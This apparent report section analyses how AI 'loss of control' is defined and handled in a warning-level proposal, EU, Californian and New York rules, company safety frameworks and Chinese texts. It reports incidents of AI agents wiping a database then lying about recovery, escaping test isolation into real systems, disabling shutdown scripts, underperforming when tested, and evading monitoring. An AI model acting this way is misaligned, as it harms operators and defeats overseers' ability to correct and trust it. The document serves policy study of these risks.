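Intelligence agencies have long had to judge a danger before it arrives, often while an adversary is hiding its preparations. During the Cold War, American analysts developed a method called indications and warning to anticipate missile launches and troop movements. They decided in advance which developments would suggest an attack, watched for them, and linked them to prepared responses.

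In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology proposed using this method for AI. The institute defines loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system has diverged so far from its authorised constraints that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert unwanted outcomes. This definition combines the two readings, because the system must have left its authorised scope, as in the operational reading, and people must also have lost the ability to put things right.

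An *indicator* is a behaviour that would suggest progress towards that state, and an *indication* is a documented case of it, in a laboratory or in real use. The proposal has seven indicators:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned;
- manipulation of vulnerable users, operators or other AI systems;
- deception, by giving people false beliefs or leaving out important information;
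- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown or correction;
- unauthorised acquisition of resources, such as access to a restricted network;
- goal misgeneralisation, as when the agent in the coin experiment learned the wrong goal;
- drift, or a gradual loss of alignment while the system is in use.

The indications then determine a warning level, much like the levels that governments use for terrorism.

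| Level | Main signs |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications in research, testing or use |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in use, or several studies that find the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents with a consistent pattern, or two indicators together |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
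| 5 | Control mechanisms fail and harm occurs on a large scale |

Policymakers would use the levels to decide when to ask developers for information, when to require safeguards and when to intervene. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma, who co-wrote the proposal, distinguishes Level 3, where people can still reverse the situation, from Level 4, where they may start to lose that ability.

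The method's main advantage is that it combines laboratory findings with real incidents. Governments could respond to a sign of trouble before anyone had proved that a disaster was possible. They could also agree in advance on what counts as a sign, which would make signs harder to explain away when they appear.

The proposal says that all seven indicators have already appeared in some form, but it does not assign a current level. This omission is prudent because the proposal's criteria can point to very different levels. In one of its examples, a coding agent wiped a company's database, then invented over 4,000 user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. The Institute for Security and Technology calls the incident isolated and quickly contained, which suggests Level 2.

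But it also connects the agent's behaviour with deception, self-preservation and scheming. The case therefore combines three indicators with concealment and measurable harm, all of which are signs of Level 4. The proposal does not specify whether an event must show every sign of that level. If a few are enough, a government could declare a severe emergency over an incident that people had already dealt with.

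Some of the indicators are also very broad. The proposal cites a study of more than 7,700 AI-generated files that found security flaws in about 12% of the code, and treats this as goal misgeneralisation. The models may have learned to write code that works rather than code that is secure, but they may also just be bad at security, a common weakness among human programmers too. If every common weakness counts as a sign of loss of control, the warning level will soon become meaningless.

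The levels treat behaviour in a controlled test as less serious than behaviour in real use, but the Hugging Face attack, five months later, began in a test and reached a real company. A government that waited for incidents in released products could have missed it.

Above all, analysts must be able to detect the indicators. Deception and scheming are indicators because they hide other things. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, wrote after the summer's incidents that detection had not kept pace with AI's capabilities. According to the original proposal, by Level 4 a system may already be in wide use and act faster than people can respond.

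### False reassurance, false alarms and acting too late

The most dangerous error on either reading is to conclude wrongly that a system is safe. On the operational reading, an assessor can do this because no unreversed departures have been recorded for a while. At a rate of 0.1 a month, the office company has about a 55% chance of seeing none in six months, even if it detects every one. On the threshold reading, the assessor can be misled by a score below the limit when the agent is already doing damage with the abilities it has.

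False alarms on the operational reading come mostly from harmless departures. If the office company treated all 20 departures a month as emergencies, including the 18 that its monitoring stopped, staff would probably start ignoring the warnings. On the threshold reading, a false alarm might halt useful research on a securely isolated model. It might also come from a test that is much easier than the real world, such as the replication experiment, which used undefended servers.

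The operational reading can lead people to act too late because it gives most weight to events that have already happened. Acting late is tolerable if staff can reverse the first serious departure, but it would be no use if they couldn't.

Capability tests should give earlier warning, but capability can rise sharply between one test and the next. In the replication experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 16% of the runs it did not refuse, and Opus 4.6, released three months later, succeeded in 81%. A developer with a 50% limit would have gone from well below it to far above it in one release. Repeated tests during training might have given some warning that a test after each release would not.

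Past incidents and tests do not reliably predict how more capable systems will behave. Inc. Russia reports that AISI's leaders warned the British prime minister, in a letter published on 30 November 2026, that there was no reliable evidence existing safeguards would control more powerful systems. Much of the data on how AI speeds up research came from the developers' own assessments.

### Using both kinds of evidence

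The best reason to use both readings is that each provides information needed to apply the other. An assessor can use capability tests to decide which monitoring rate to believe. For example, the office company could instruct a copy of its agent, in a secure environment, to leave its scope and avoid the monitoring. If monitoring still stopped 90% of the attempts, and staff still reversed nearly all the rest, the original estimate of 0.1 a month would be much more credible. If monitoring stopped only 20%, the company should plan for closer to 8 a month until it improves its monitoring.

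Real departures and near misses then help indicate whether the agent tends to do what the test showed it can do. If the copy easily evades monitoring when instructed to, but an independent audit of real departures finds only accidents, the lower estimate may be about right for now. The company would still have little protection if the agent's behaviour changed.

The high score is a reason to test and maintain the model's isolation, but it isn't enough to show that the laboratory must delete the model. If the laboratory later wanted to connect the model to other systems, staff could start with a few permissions and actions they knew they could reverse, and record what the model did. Its clean record in isolation would be a poor substitute for this trial.

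The assessor also has to decide what to do when the two assessments disagree. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each one misses 20% of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and that their errors are independent. A regulator who acts when either assessment flags a system will miss 4% of dangerous systems but wrongly restrict 19% of safe ones. A regulator who acts only when both do will wrongly restrict 1% of safe systems but miss 36% of dangerous ones.

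Acting on either warning seems right when the harm could be irreversible, at least if the action is modest, such as a further test or a temporary limit on access. Waiting for stronger evidence is easier to defend before a long halt or a recall, because a mistake would have much more serious consequences.

The 4% figure depends on the same assumption that failed for the office agent. A system that recognises tests may also be good at avoiding monitoring, so both assessments may miss the same dangerous systems. In the worst case, the regulator would miss the full 20%. Some evidence should therefore come from sources the system cannot influence, such as logs it cannot edit and inspections of what its credentials allow it to reach.

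## Which meaning laws, codes and company frameworks adopt

Laws, codes and companies' own published policies specify what developers of frontier models must assess and when they must report. These texts rarely define loss of control in full. Carlucci and colleagues found that neither California's law on frontier AI nor the EU code of practice has a definition complete enough to guide consistent oversight. The duties attached to the term often show what it means in practice better than the definitions do.

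A hypothetical event makes those duties easier to compare. A developer tells an agent built on its newest model to look for bugs in the developer's own software. The agent finds a password in an old file, uses it to enter another company's server and copies some source code. Staff notice after four hours, stop the agent and warn the other company. Nobody is hurt, and the clean-up costs $40,000. The developer lost control on the operational reading but not on the threshold reading, because staff could stop the agent as soon as they noticed.

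### The EU code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter concerns only the most advanced models. The chairs who led the drafting expected this chapter to apply to 5 to 15 companies.

Loss of control is one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The definition in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the code, refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This wording fits the operational reading. It sets no level of capability and, unlike the definition in the International AI Safety Report, doesn't require the loss to be permanent.

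The method of assessment, however, follows the threshold reading. Signatories must divide each risk into measurable tiers defined by what a model can do, though the definitions may also include its propensities or other measures. For some risks, signatories may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable, but the code does not allow this for loss of control.

A company might, for example, set three tiers. A model reaches the first if it can work for a day without help, the second if it can switch off monitoring on a test network, and the third if it can set up copies of itself that engineers fail to remove. If the company's best model is in the second tier, the company must estimate when it will have a model in the third. It must also describe in advance the safeguards it would need by then.

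Signatories must run lighter tests during development and complete a full assessment before they release a model. After release, they must monitor the model and give independent evaluators access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They must leave a safety margin in case their tests underestimated the model or someone bypasses the safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, they must not proceed, and they may have to restrict or recall the model.

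The reporting rules depend on what happened. Signatories must send a first report to the EU's AI Office within a fixed time of learning that their model led, or probably led, to one of the following results.

| Result | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the escape or theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
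| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

Loss of control is not on this list. If staff could not stop an agent for a week, but it broke into nothing and did no serious harm, these deadlines would not apply. If a criminal used an agent to steal a hospital's records and controlled it throughout, the developer would probably have to report within five days. A blackout that engineers repair in three hours falls outside the wording about infrastructure because it is not irreversible, but the developer might still have to report it as a cyberattack or as serious property damage.

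In the hypothetical event, the agent's intrusion looks like a cyberattack, so the developer probably has five days to report it. The developer could argue that the breach was not "serious", a word the code does not define. If the agent had opened forbidden files only on its own developer's network, the case for reporting would be much weaker.

That milder version might still count as a near miss, which the code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories must consider near misses when they assess risk. If a near miss suggests that the risks are no longer acceptable, they must review their whole safety framework. But under the incident rules, data on near misses reach the AI Office only as part of a report on a serious incident.

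### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 also has one test for assessment and another for incidents. Developers must assess "catastrophic risk", which the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single very harmful incident. The incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things in it:

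- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as theft or murder, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade "the control of its frontier developer or user".

Like the operational reading, the last two describe events, but they require harm that excludes nearly all the events the operational reading would count. The risk need only be foreseeable, so a developer must also consider a capable model that has never misbehaved. Every three months, developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*.

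The threshold for incident reporting is lower. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists four kinds of critical safety incident, including "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", so one injured person is enough. Booth's explanation of why OpenAI did not have to disclose the Hugging Face attack is too simple because it relies on the figures in the definition of catastrophic risk. If the attack caused no injury, it would not have met the loss-of-control clause either, so Booth may still be right that OpenAI did not have to disclose it.

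Two of the other kinds are harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury. The fourth requires no harm. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that it applies when a model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This clause combines the readings, because a report requires an actual failure of oversight, but the failure matters as evidence of harm the model might do later.

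California law would not require the developer to report the hypothetical event, because nobody was injured. If the agent had also deleted a few log entries to hide the intrusion from its developer, the deception clause might apply. The developer would then have to decide whether the missing entries made a disaster with 50 casualties materially more likely, and it could reasonably decide that they didn't.

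When someone is injured, whether a report is due can depend on the meaning of "loss of control". Suppose an agent that runs laboratory equipment starts an unapproved experiment and burns a technician, who then presses the stop button. On the operational reading, this was a loss of control that caused an injury. On the threshold reading, people never lost control because the button worked, so this clause would not apply. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* gives the reporting deadline as 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent.

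### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes no reporting duties before then. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment defines "large" developers, who have additional duties, by revenue instead of computing power.

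Pozza, Scott and White write in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the amendment also aligns some key definitions with California's. A contained event without injuries will therefore probably not count as a critical safety incident in New York either. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

The shorter deadline does not guarantee an earlier report, because the due date also depends on when the reporting period starts. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the governor's memo on the agreed changes, which gives developers 72 hours from when they determine that a critical safety incident has occurred. If a developer discovered an incident on 1 March and took three weeks to decide that it qualified, its report would be due in California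 on 16 March and, under the memo's terms, in New York on 25 March.

A report must include "the reasons the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident", according to IRMI, a publisher of reference material on risk and insurance. Developers who report a loss of control will therefore have to explain what they take the phrase to mean. The new office that will receive the reports can make rules, so it could define the phrase itself. But it will not hear from developers who conclude that an incident does not qualify.

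### Three company frameworks

Company frameworks assess models using capability thresholds, behavioural tests, and judgements about whether a model's abilities and behaviour are acceptable given its safeguards.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's policy used to link a capability threshold to a separate judgement about safeguards. Once a model crossed the threshold called AI R&D-4, a level of ability at AI research and development, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

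Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, giving the judgement a larger role. The company now publishes safety roadmaps with detailed goals, and risk reports that quantify the risk across all its deployed models. Version 3.4 of the policy (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has sections on both kinds of document and on external review. A risk estimate can reflect good safeguards, which a capability score leaves out. But a risk estimate is harder for outsiders to verify than a test score, so the reviewers' independence matters a great deal.

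#### OpenAI

OpenAI's two frameworks categorize risks differently. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, includes loss of control among its main risk categories, as the EU code does. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets capability thresholds in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists autonomous replication and the ability to bypass safeguards only as "research categories", though they are among the abilities that matter most on the threshold reading. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes these categories as areas that OpenAI does not yet understand well enough or cannot yet test properly. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, adds that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards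 against misalignment, so a model that was weak at hacking could become very good at automating AI research without triggering them.

Incidents can also be evidence of whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. In July 2026, AI safety experts told Fortune that the attack on Hugging Face might mean OpenAI had already passed its own red lines (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*). They inferred the models' capability from what the agents had done. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

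By then OpenAI was preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a process that uses all three kinds of test. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before it reaches the public. Reviewers consider evidence of how the model behaved throughout training and judge whether the combined protections are enough for its capabilities and access. OpenAI now also writes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

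Some of OpenAI's new tests address the threshold reading directly. Teams of the company's strongest models repeatedly try to break out of its research systems, reach the live internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. If they fail, that is useful evidence that people could contain such models, though they might be failing on purpose. OpenAI says it has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's standards. OpenAI's safety group and a committee of its foundation's board oversee these decisions, so the judgement remains mostly internal.

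#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, relies most clearly on capability levels. The previous version set a threshold at the point where a model's reasoning would give it "the potential to undermine human control", assuming no further safeguards. This is an enabling threshold, so a model could reach it while locked in a laboratory it had no realistic chance of escaping. OpenAI's reviewers, by contrast, might allow research on the same model to continue because the laboratory was secure.

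Google DeepMind called those levels exploratory and did not use them to decide whether a risk was acceptable. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, version 3.1 merges misalignment with AI research in a single risk area and adds "tracked capability levels" in some areas. The commentary calls these levels an improvement but says the framework still depends on the company's internal judgement, with little external accountability.

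### Yellow and red lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework with two kinds of limit. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome. A yellow line is an early warning, tied to a specific scenario that could lead to that outcome. The laboratory places each model in one of three zones. Developers can deploy green-zone models as usual, must add safeguards for yellow-zone models, and must suspend development or deployment of red-zone models.

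Loss of control is one of the framework's four broad categories of risk. The laboratory's first technical assessment covered seven areas, including deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion between models. Yellow lines work much like the warning thresholds in Western company policies, but the Chinese analysis covers the environment in which people use the model and the source of the threat as well as the capability that would enable harm.

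The tests are also partly behavioural, like the server-balancing test in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (version 1.5, February 2026). The framework therefore combines what a system could do, the focus of the threshold reading, with evidence about what it tends to do. This is sensible, but it makes the colours harder to interpret, because a yellow result might reflect a stronger model or a more permissive environment.

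### Who would report the contained event

The agent that entered another company's server would have very different consequences under each text.

| Text | Consequence of the event |
|---|---|
| EU code | A report within 5 days, if the breach was serious |
| SB 53 | No report, unless the agent's deception showed materially greater catastrophic risk |
| RAISE Act | No report before 2027, and probably none afterwards |
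| Anthropic | Evidence for a risk report |
| OpenAI | An internal report, then possibly voluntary publication |
| Google DeepMind | A reason to test the model again, if the event suggests greater capability |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | A reason to reconsider the model's zone |

In 2026, probably only the EU code would require the developer to notify a government, and the break-in would be the reason. If the agent had strayed only within its developer's own network, probably no government would learn of it.

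In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki. The company knew but did not disclose it, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. After Reuters reported the episode in September, OpenAI said that it had not amounted to a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already made public. The agents clearly exceeded their authorised scope, so on the operational reading OpenAI had lost control of them. But at the time, OpenAI based its disclosure decisions on whether there had been a security incident.

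OpenAI then adopted a disclosure framework for misalignment that comes much closer to the operational reading. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes a process in which researchers report unintended behaviour to senior safety staff, who decide whether to investigate further. OpenAI published six cases at once. In one from October 2025, a model could not find the information it needed for a test, so it uploaded a file to a public website and tried to cite that file in its answer. Nobody was hurt, and none of the state laws would have required a report.

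Such disclosures are valuable because outsiders would otherwise learn about small departures mainly from the victims. But they are voluntary, and OpenAI chooses which cases to publish. The company warns that the six reports do not show how often misalignment occurs. It also notes that the industry has no standard for such disclosures, so a competitor could keep identical events secret without breaking any rule.

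### Assessment by capability, reporting by harm

Assessment duties tend to follow the threshold reading. The EU's tiers, Google DeepMind's capability levels and OpenAI's tracked categories all require action based on what a model can do, before it has done any harm. The main exceptions are SB 53, which requires developers to assess the risk of certain very harmful incidents, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's newer judgements about safeguards.

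Reporting duties fit the operational reading less well. They concern events, but whether an event must be reported usually depends on the harm. In California, SB 53's loss-of-control clause applies only if the loss of control causes death or injury, and under the EU code a developer may have to report an event in which nobody lost control. Of the provisions in these laws, SB 53's deception clause comes closest to making a failure of oversight reportable in itself, but the failure must also show an increased risk of catastrophe.

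As a result, when a model exceeds its limits without causing harm, the incident may be too small to report and may not change the model's capability tier. A government could therefore receive excellent assessments of what models can do without learning how often they exceed their limits.

Lawmakers have good reasons to require harm. An injury is easier to verify than a loss of control, and a state office could not investigate every case of an agent opening a forbidden file. The office agent in the earlier example left its scope 20 times a month. If 500 companies each ran one such agent and reported every departure, the state would receive 10,000 reports a month, nearly all of them trivial.

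But a harm requirement makes reporting useless as an early warning. A better compromise would be for developers to report serious departures individually and the rest as totals, grouped by type and by how long staff took to stop them. California could collect the totals with the assessments of internal use that developers already submit every three months. Regulators would have to interpret the totals carefully, because a company that improved its monitoring would find more departures and might appear less safe than one that did no monitoring.

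## How American and Chinese texts define the term

American and Chinese experts have tried to define loss of control, which laws and company policies mostly leave undefined. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing have run a Track 2 dialogue (unofficial talks between experts) on AI in national security since 2019. Each side writes its own glossary to show the other what it means by a term. Both sides published entries on loss of control on 20 January 2026, according to the Brookings and Tsinghua CISS pages.

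Neither entry binds a government. Brookings states that its definitions are not official or authoritative and that official policy would supersede them. Li Qiang, who directs a military law institute at China University of Political Science and Law, wrote the entry for Tsinghua CISS. He found no definition of loss of control for AI in the Chinese literature, so he built one from general dictionaries, a military textbook and recent policy documents.

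### The two entries, clause by clause

| | American entry | Chinese entry |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Not a condition | Fails to operate "in accordance with human-intended objectives" |
| What people cannot do | "direct or oversee" the system | Exercise "effective oversight and intervention" |
| How many conditions | One | Two, and either is enough |
| Causes named | Misalignment and a capability for deception, self-improvement and self-replication, among others | None in the main definition |

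The American definition depends on whether people can direct and oversee an AI system, while half of the Chinese definition depends on whether the system does what people intended. Suppose a court uses AI to summarise judgments, and a clerk corrects a summary that names the wrong winner. This is not a loss of control in the American sense, because the clerk could direct and oversee the system throughout. It is one under the English version of the Chinese entry, because the system did not do what people intended.

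The Chinese original seems narrower because it uses *buneng* (不能, "cannot") where the English has "fails to". A system that writes one bad summary has failed to follow its objectives, but that hardly shows that it cannot follow them. A negotiator who worked only from the English might think that the Chinese side counts every malfunction as loss of control.

The clauses about people differ too. In ordinary English, the American phrase "unable to direct or oversee" means unable to do either. Staff who can watch an agent misbehave but can't stop it are still overseeing it, so on a strict reading they haven't lost control. Under the Chinese definition they have, because keeping control requires being able to oversee the system *and* intervene. The American experts may well have meant that losing either ability is enough, but their wording is ambiguous.

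The American entry doesn't define loss of control as a threshold, although the causes it lists are among those that worry people who hold the threshold reading. The list is open-ended, and a system with none of the listed abilities would meet the definition if a broken connection prevented people from directing or overseeing it.

Tsinghua CISS specifies causes only for "behavioral loss of control", a narrower term from a Chinese white paper on AI agents. It covers an agent that leaves its preset course because of misaligned objectives, poor resource management or gradual drift, with unpredictable physical consequences. An agent that only leaked emails would presumably fall outside the term, because the consequences would not be physical.

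Neither main definition mentions permanence, harm or a level of capability. Brookings covers severity under other terms, such as existential risk, which includes the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of the world's population. It also defines controllability separately, as requiring people to understand how a system makes decisions. Under the American definitions, if people can direct and oversee a system but don't understand how it makes decisions, the system lacks controllability even though no one has lost control of it. Li treats loss of control simply as the opposite of control.

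### A standard, weapons knowledge and a borrowed legal test

English readers could easily misunderstand the word "threshold" in Li's entry. According to Tsinghua CISS, once someone has defined control, any situation that doesn't reach "such a threshold" is a loss of control. This threshold is a standard that people's control must meet, whereas in the threshold reading, an AI's capability rises past some level. Control over a delivery robot with jammed steering would fall below Li's standard, even though the robot has hardly any capability.

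The Chinese sentence has no word for "threshold". It refers only to cases that do not reach the control in question, so the apparent similarity to the threshold reading comes from the translation.

Li also includes a passage from version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework on loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It warns that models learn the basic theory of such weapons from their training data and can look up more when they answer a question. Extremists could then use the models to design or make weapons, and existing controls on that knowledge would stop working.

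In this case, the knowledge escapes control, while the AI may do exactly what its user asks. American texts usually call this misuse. The Chinese entry also uses "misuse" when it recommends controls on who may use AI and for what, so it has the vocabulary to make the distinction. But a Chinese official who reported a "loss of control" might be referring to a terrorist's use of an AI that followed instructions.

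The third unusual feature comes from international law, which has two tests for whether a state controls an armed group. According to Tsinghua CISS, a state has *overall control* if it finances, trains, equips or supports the group and also helps organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. *Effective control* requires proof that the state directly ordered the particular acts. Li suggests applying both tests by analogy, with the AI system in place of the armed group.

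Suppose a company trains an agent, gives it tools and plans its assignment, which is to test the company's own software. The agent breaks into a competitor's network instead. The company has overall control of the agent but not effective control, because nobody ordered the break-in.

The analogy is useful for deciding who should answer for the damage, which is close to the purpose of the original tests. It is less useful for deciding whether people have lost control, because neither test depends on whether anyone could have stopped the act. People use agents to avoid ordering each step, so under the stricter test they would lack effective control of almost everything an agent does. The "effective oversight" in Li's own definition must therefore mean something weaker.

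### A crisis that is out of control

The American glossary, from Brookings, also has a separate entry for an "out of control AI-powered military crisis", where control refers to the crisis rather than to an AI system. Such a crisis can arise in two ways. A design or technical failure in a military system may set off a chain reaction that governments cannot halt quickly, or at all. Or a government may use such a system when governments have little confidence about which of their own actions will escalate the conflict, or whether the other side's escalation is deliberate.

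The AI may work perfectly in the second kind of crisis. If an admiral orders a naval drone to fire on a ship, and the other government cannot tell whether the shot was ordered or caused by a fault, the crisis may be out of control even though the drone obeyed its orders. An official who used "loss of control" for both would combine two problems with different remedies, since a hotline might calm the crisis but wouldn't repair a drone that ignored its orders.

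### *Shikong*, *kekong* and *anquan*

*Shikong* (失控) combines a character for losing with one for control. Tsinghua CISS gives the word two dimensions: a person or machine may stop operating by the rules or as people wish, or people may lose the ability to operate and manage it. The English phrase "loss of control" fits the second better, because it implies that someone had control and lost it. *Shikong* can also describe the thing itself, much as English speakers say a car is "out of control."

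Chinese writers can use more specific terms. In *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作*, a commentary for the business news outlet Yicai, Zheng (2026) uses *yuejie* (越界, "crossing a boundary") for what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face and *quanmian shikong* (全面失控, "complete loss of control") for the larger danger. Zheng argues that individual boundary crossings under test conditions do not prove a complete loss of control or justify suspending all research. This distinction, made in Chinese terms, is very close to the one between the operational and threshold readings.

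*Kekong* (可控) means "controllable". Officials often pair it with *anquan* ("safe"). ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), for example, reports a foreign ministry spokesman's promise of AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable". But the word can also refer to who controls a technology. Yang Jianlei (2026), in the Communist Party journal *Hongqi Wengao*, calls for a path of AI development that is *zizhu kekong* (自主可控, "independent and controllable"), and complains that others still hold China back in advanced training chips. A chip can be *kekong* in this sense because China makes it, whether or not anyone can switch off the model that runs on it.

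The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. It covers a model's tendency to resist shutdown, which an American might put under safety, and the theft of its weights, which an American might put under security. It also covers political security. Alex Colville of the China Media Project describes Chinese *anquan* standards from March 2025 that require developers to test models with at least 2,000 questions. The standards list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". The accompanying sample questions treat the subject of Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity.

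Colville warns Western researchers not to assume that China means the same thing by AI safety as they do. His warning is a good reason to ask what a joint statement on *anquan* covers, but it applies less to loss of control. The standards he describes concern chatbot output, and a government that censors chatbots can also worry about AI agents escaping human control.

### China's AI Safety Governance Framework

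Li's definition is close to the operational reading, but the official text he consulted is not. China issued the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, under the guidance of its internet regulator. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the framework did not rule out that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and then compete with humans for control.

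Version 2.0, from September 2025, added that AI may undergo "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence" that enable it to do these things, according to the passage quoted by Tsinghua CISS. It also introduced a principle of trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. According to The Straits Times, an expert commentary on the regulator's website described the principle as a guard against risks to human survival.

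The scenario clearly fits the threshold reading, since the AI becomes able to compete for control by becoming much more capable. Because the change is a leap, evaluators might have no gradual approach to measure. The scenario also includes self-awareness, which the *International AI Safety Report* and the EU code do not require. A system that copied itself and resisted shutdown without any awareness would be just as hard to control.

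A third version followed on 14 September 2026. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), written by TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, covers both readings but places them in different risk categories. It lists escape from human control among the "derivative" risks, along with AI's effects on society and the environment. The "inherent" risks of the technology include models that refuse instructions, hide their abilities or acquire permissions without authorisation.

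As recent examples of inherent risk, TC260 cites reports of models that changed or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, and of others that deliberately did worse when they recognised a test. It also describes models that broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems to improve their test scores, which closely matches the Hugging Face attack. The committee concludes that such behaviour makes models harder to control and interrupt, and the results of safety tests harder to trust.

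In the preface, TC260 sees a "self-accelerating" trend of recursive self-improvement, in which models optimise and improve themselves. It calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of technical progress will exceed what humans can foresee and control. The possible loss of control here is over the technology's development, and it could happen even while people could still switch off every individual system.

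In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng says the framework is not mandatory law but calls it a yardstick that regulators can use to assess companies. He explains that version 1.0 focused on risks within AI and in its applications, version 2.0 gave more attention to effects on employment and ethics, and version 3.0 turned to agents because models had begun to carry out tasks.

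Official Chinese guidance on agents uses the operational reading more directly. In May 2026, China's internet regulator, economic planning agency and industry ministry issued a joint policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. According to The Straits Times, developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* adds that China has started to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety. That standard could matter more to companies than any version of the framework.

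### Leaders, ministers and party journals

Xi Jinping has the most authority of any Chinese speaker, but he has not defined "loss of control". At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he said that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that he also wanted human wisdom and international consensus to guide AI's development. It opens with four questions he posed at the conference, including how humans should coexist with machines that begin to think.

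Xi's speech is compatible with both readings, so an official could cite it to support a rule about stop buttons or a limit on self-improving AI. But the speech makes human control a political priority, so lower officials can hardly dismiss the subject.

In an article of 13 September 2026, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. According to the Straits Times, the article appeared in a government outlet, so it carries a minister's authority but is not a regulation. The danger he described would exist even if the two companies had perfect control of their models. It is a problem of *anquan* in the sense of security, and is not evidence of Chinese views on loss of control.

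Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, spoke about loss of control in operation. Outlook India reports that on 1 September Wang urged particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real production systems.

Party journals help show which views are acceptable, though their contributors do not make policy. In July 2026, *Qiushi*, the party's main theoretical journal, published a commentary under the pen name Wen Ping (2026) whose title called for technology to remain a human tool forever. In November, the journal covered the idea of an intelligence explosion.

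Zhong Yan's (2026) commentary on the journal's website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, used *shikong* in both senses. It called the Hugging Face attack a case of AI *shikong* and blamed it on America's weak attention to safety. It also cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that humans would lose control of AI completely, and the opposing view of Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines.

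Other party writers are sceptical. Yang describes AI as a tool without independent consciousness and says people panic about machines replacing them because they understand the technology poorly. That view is hard to reconcile with the framework's scenario of a self-aware AI that seeks power, so there is no single party line on what AI could become.

### American official statements

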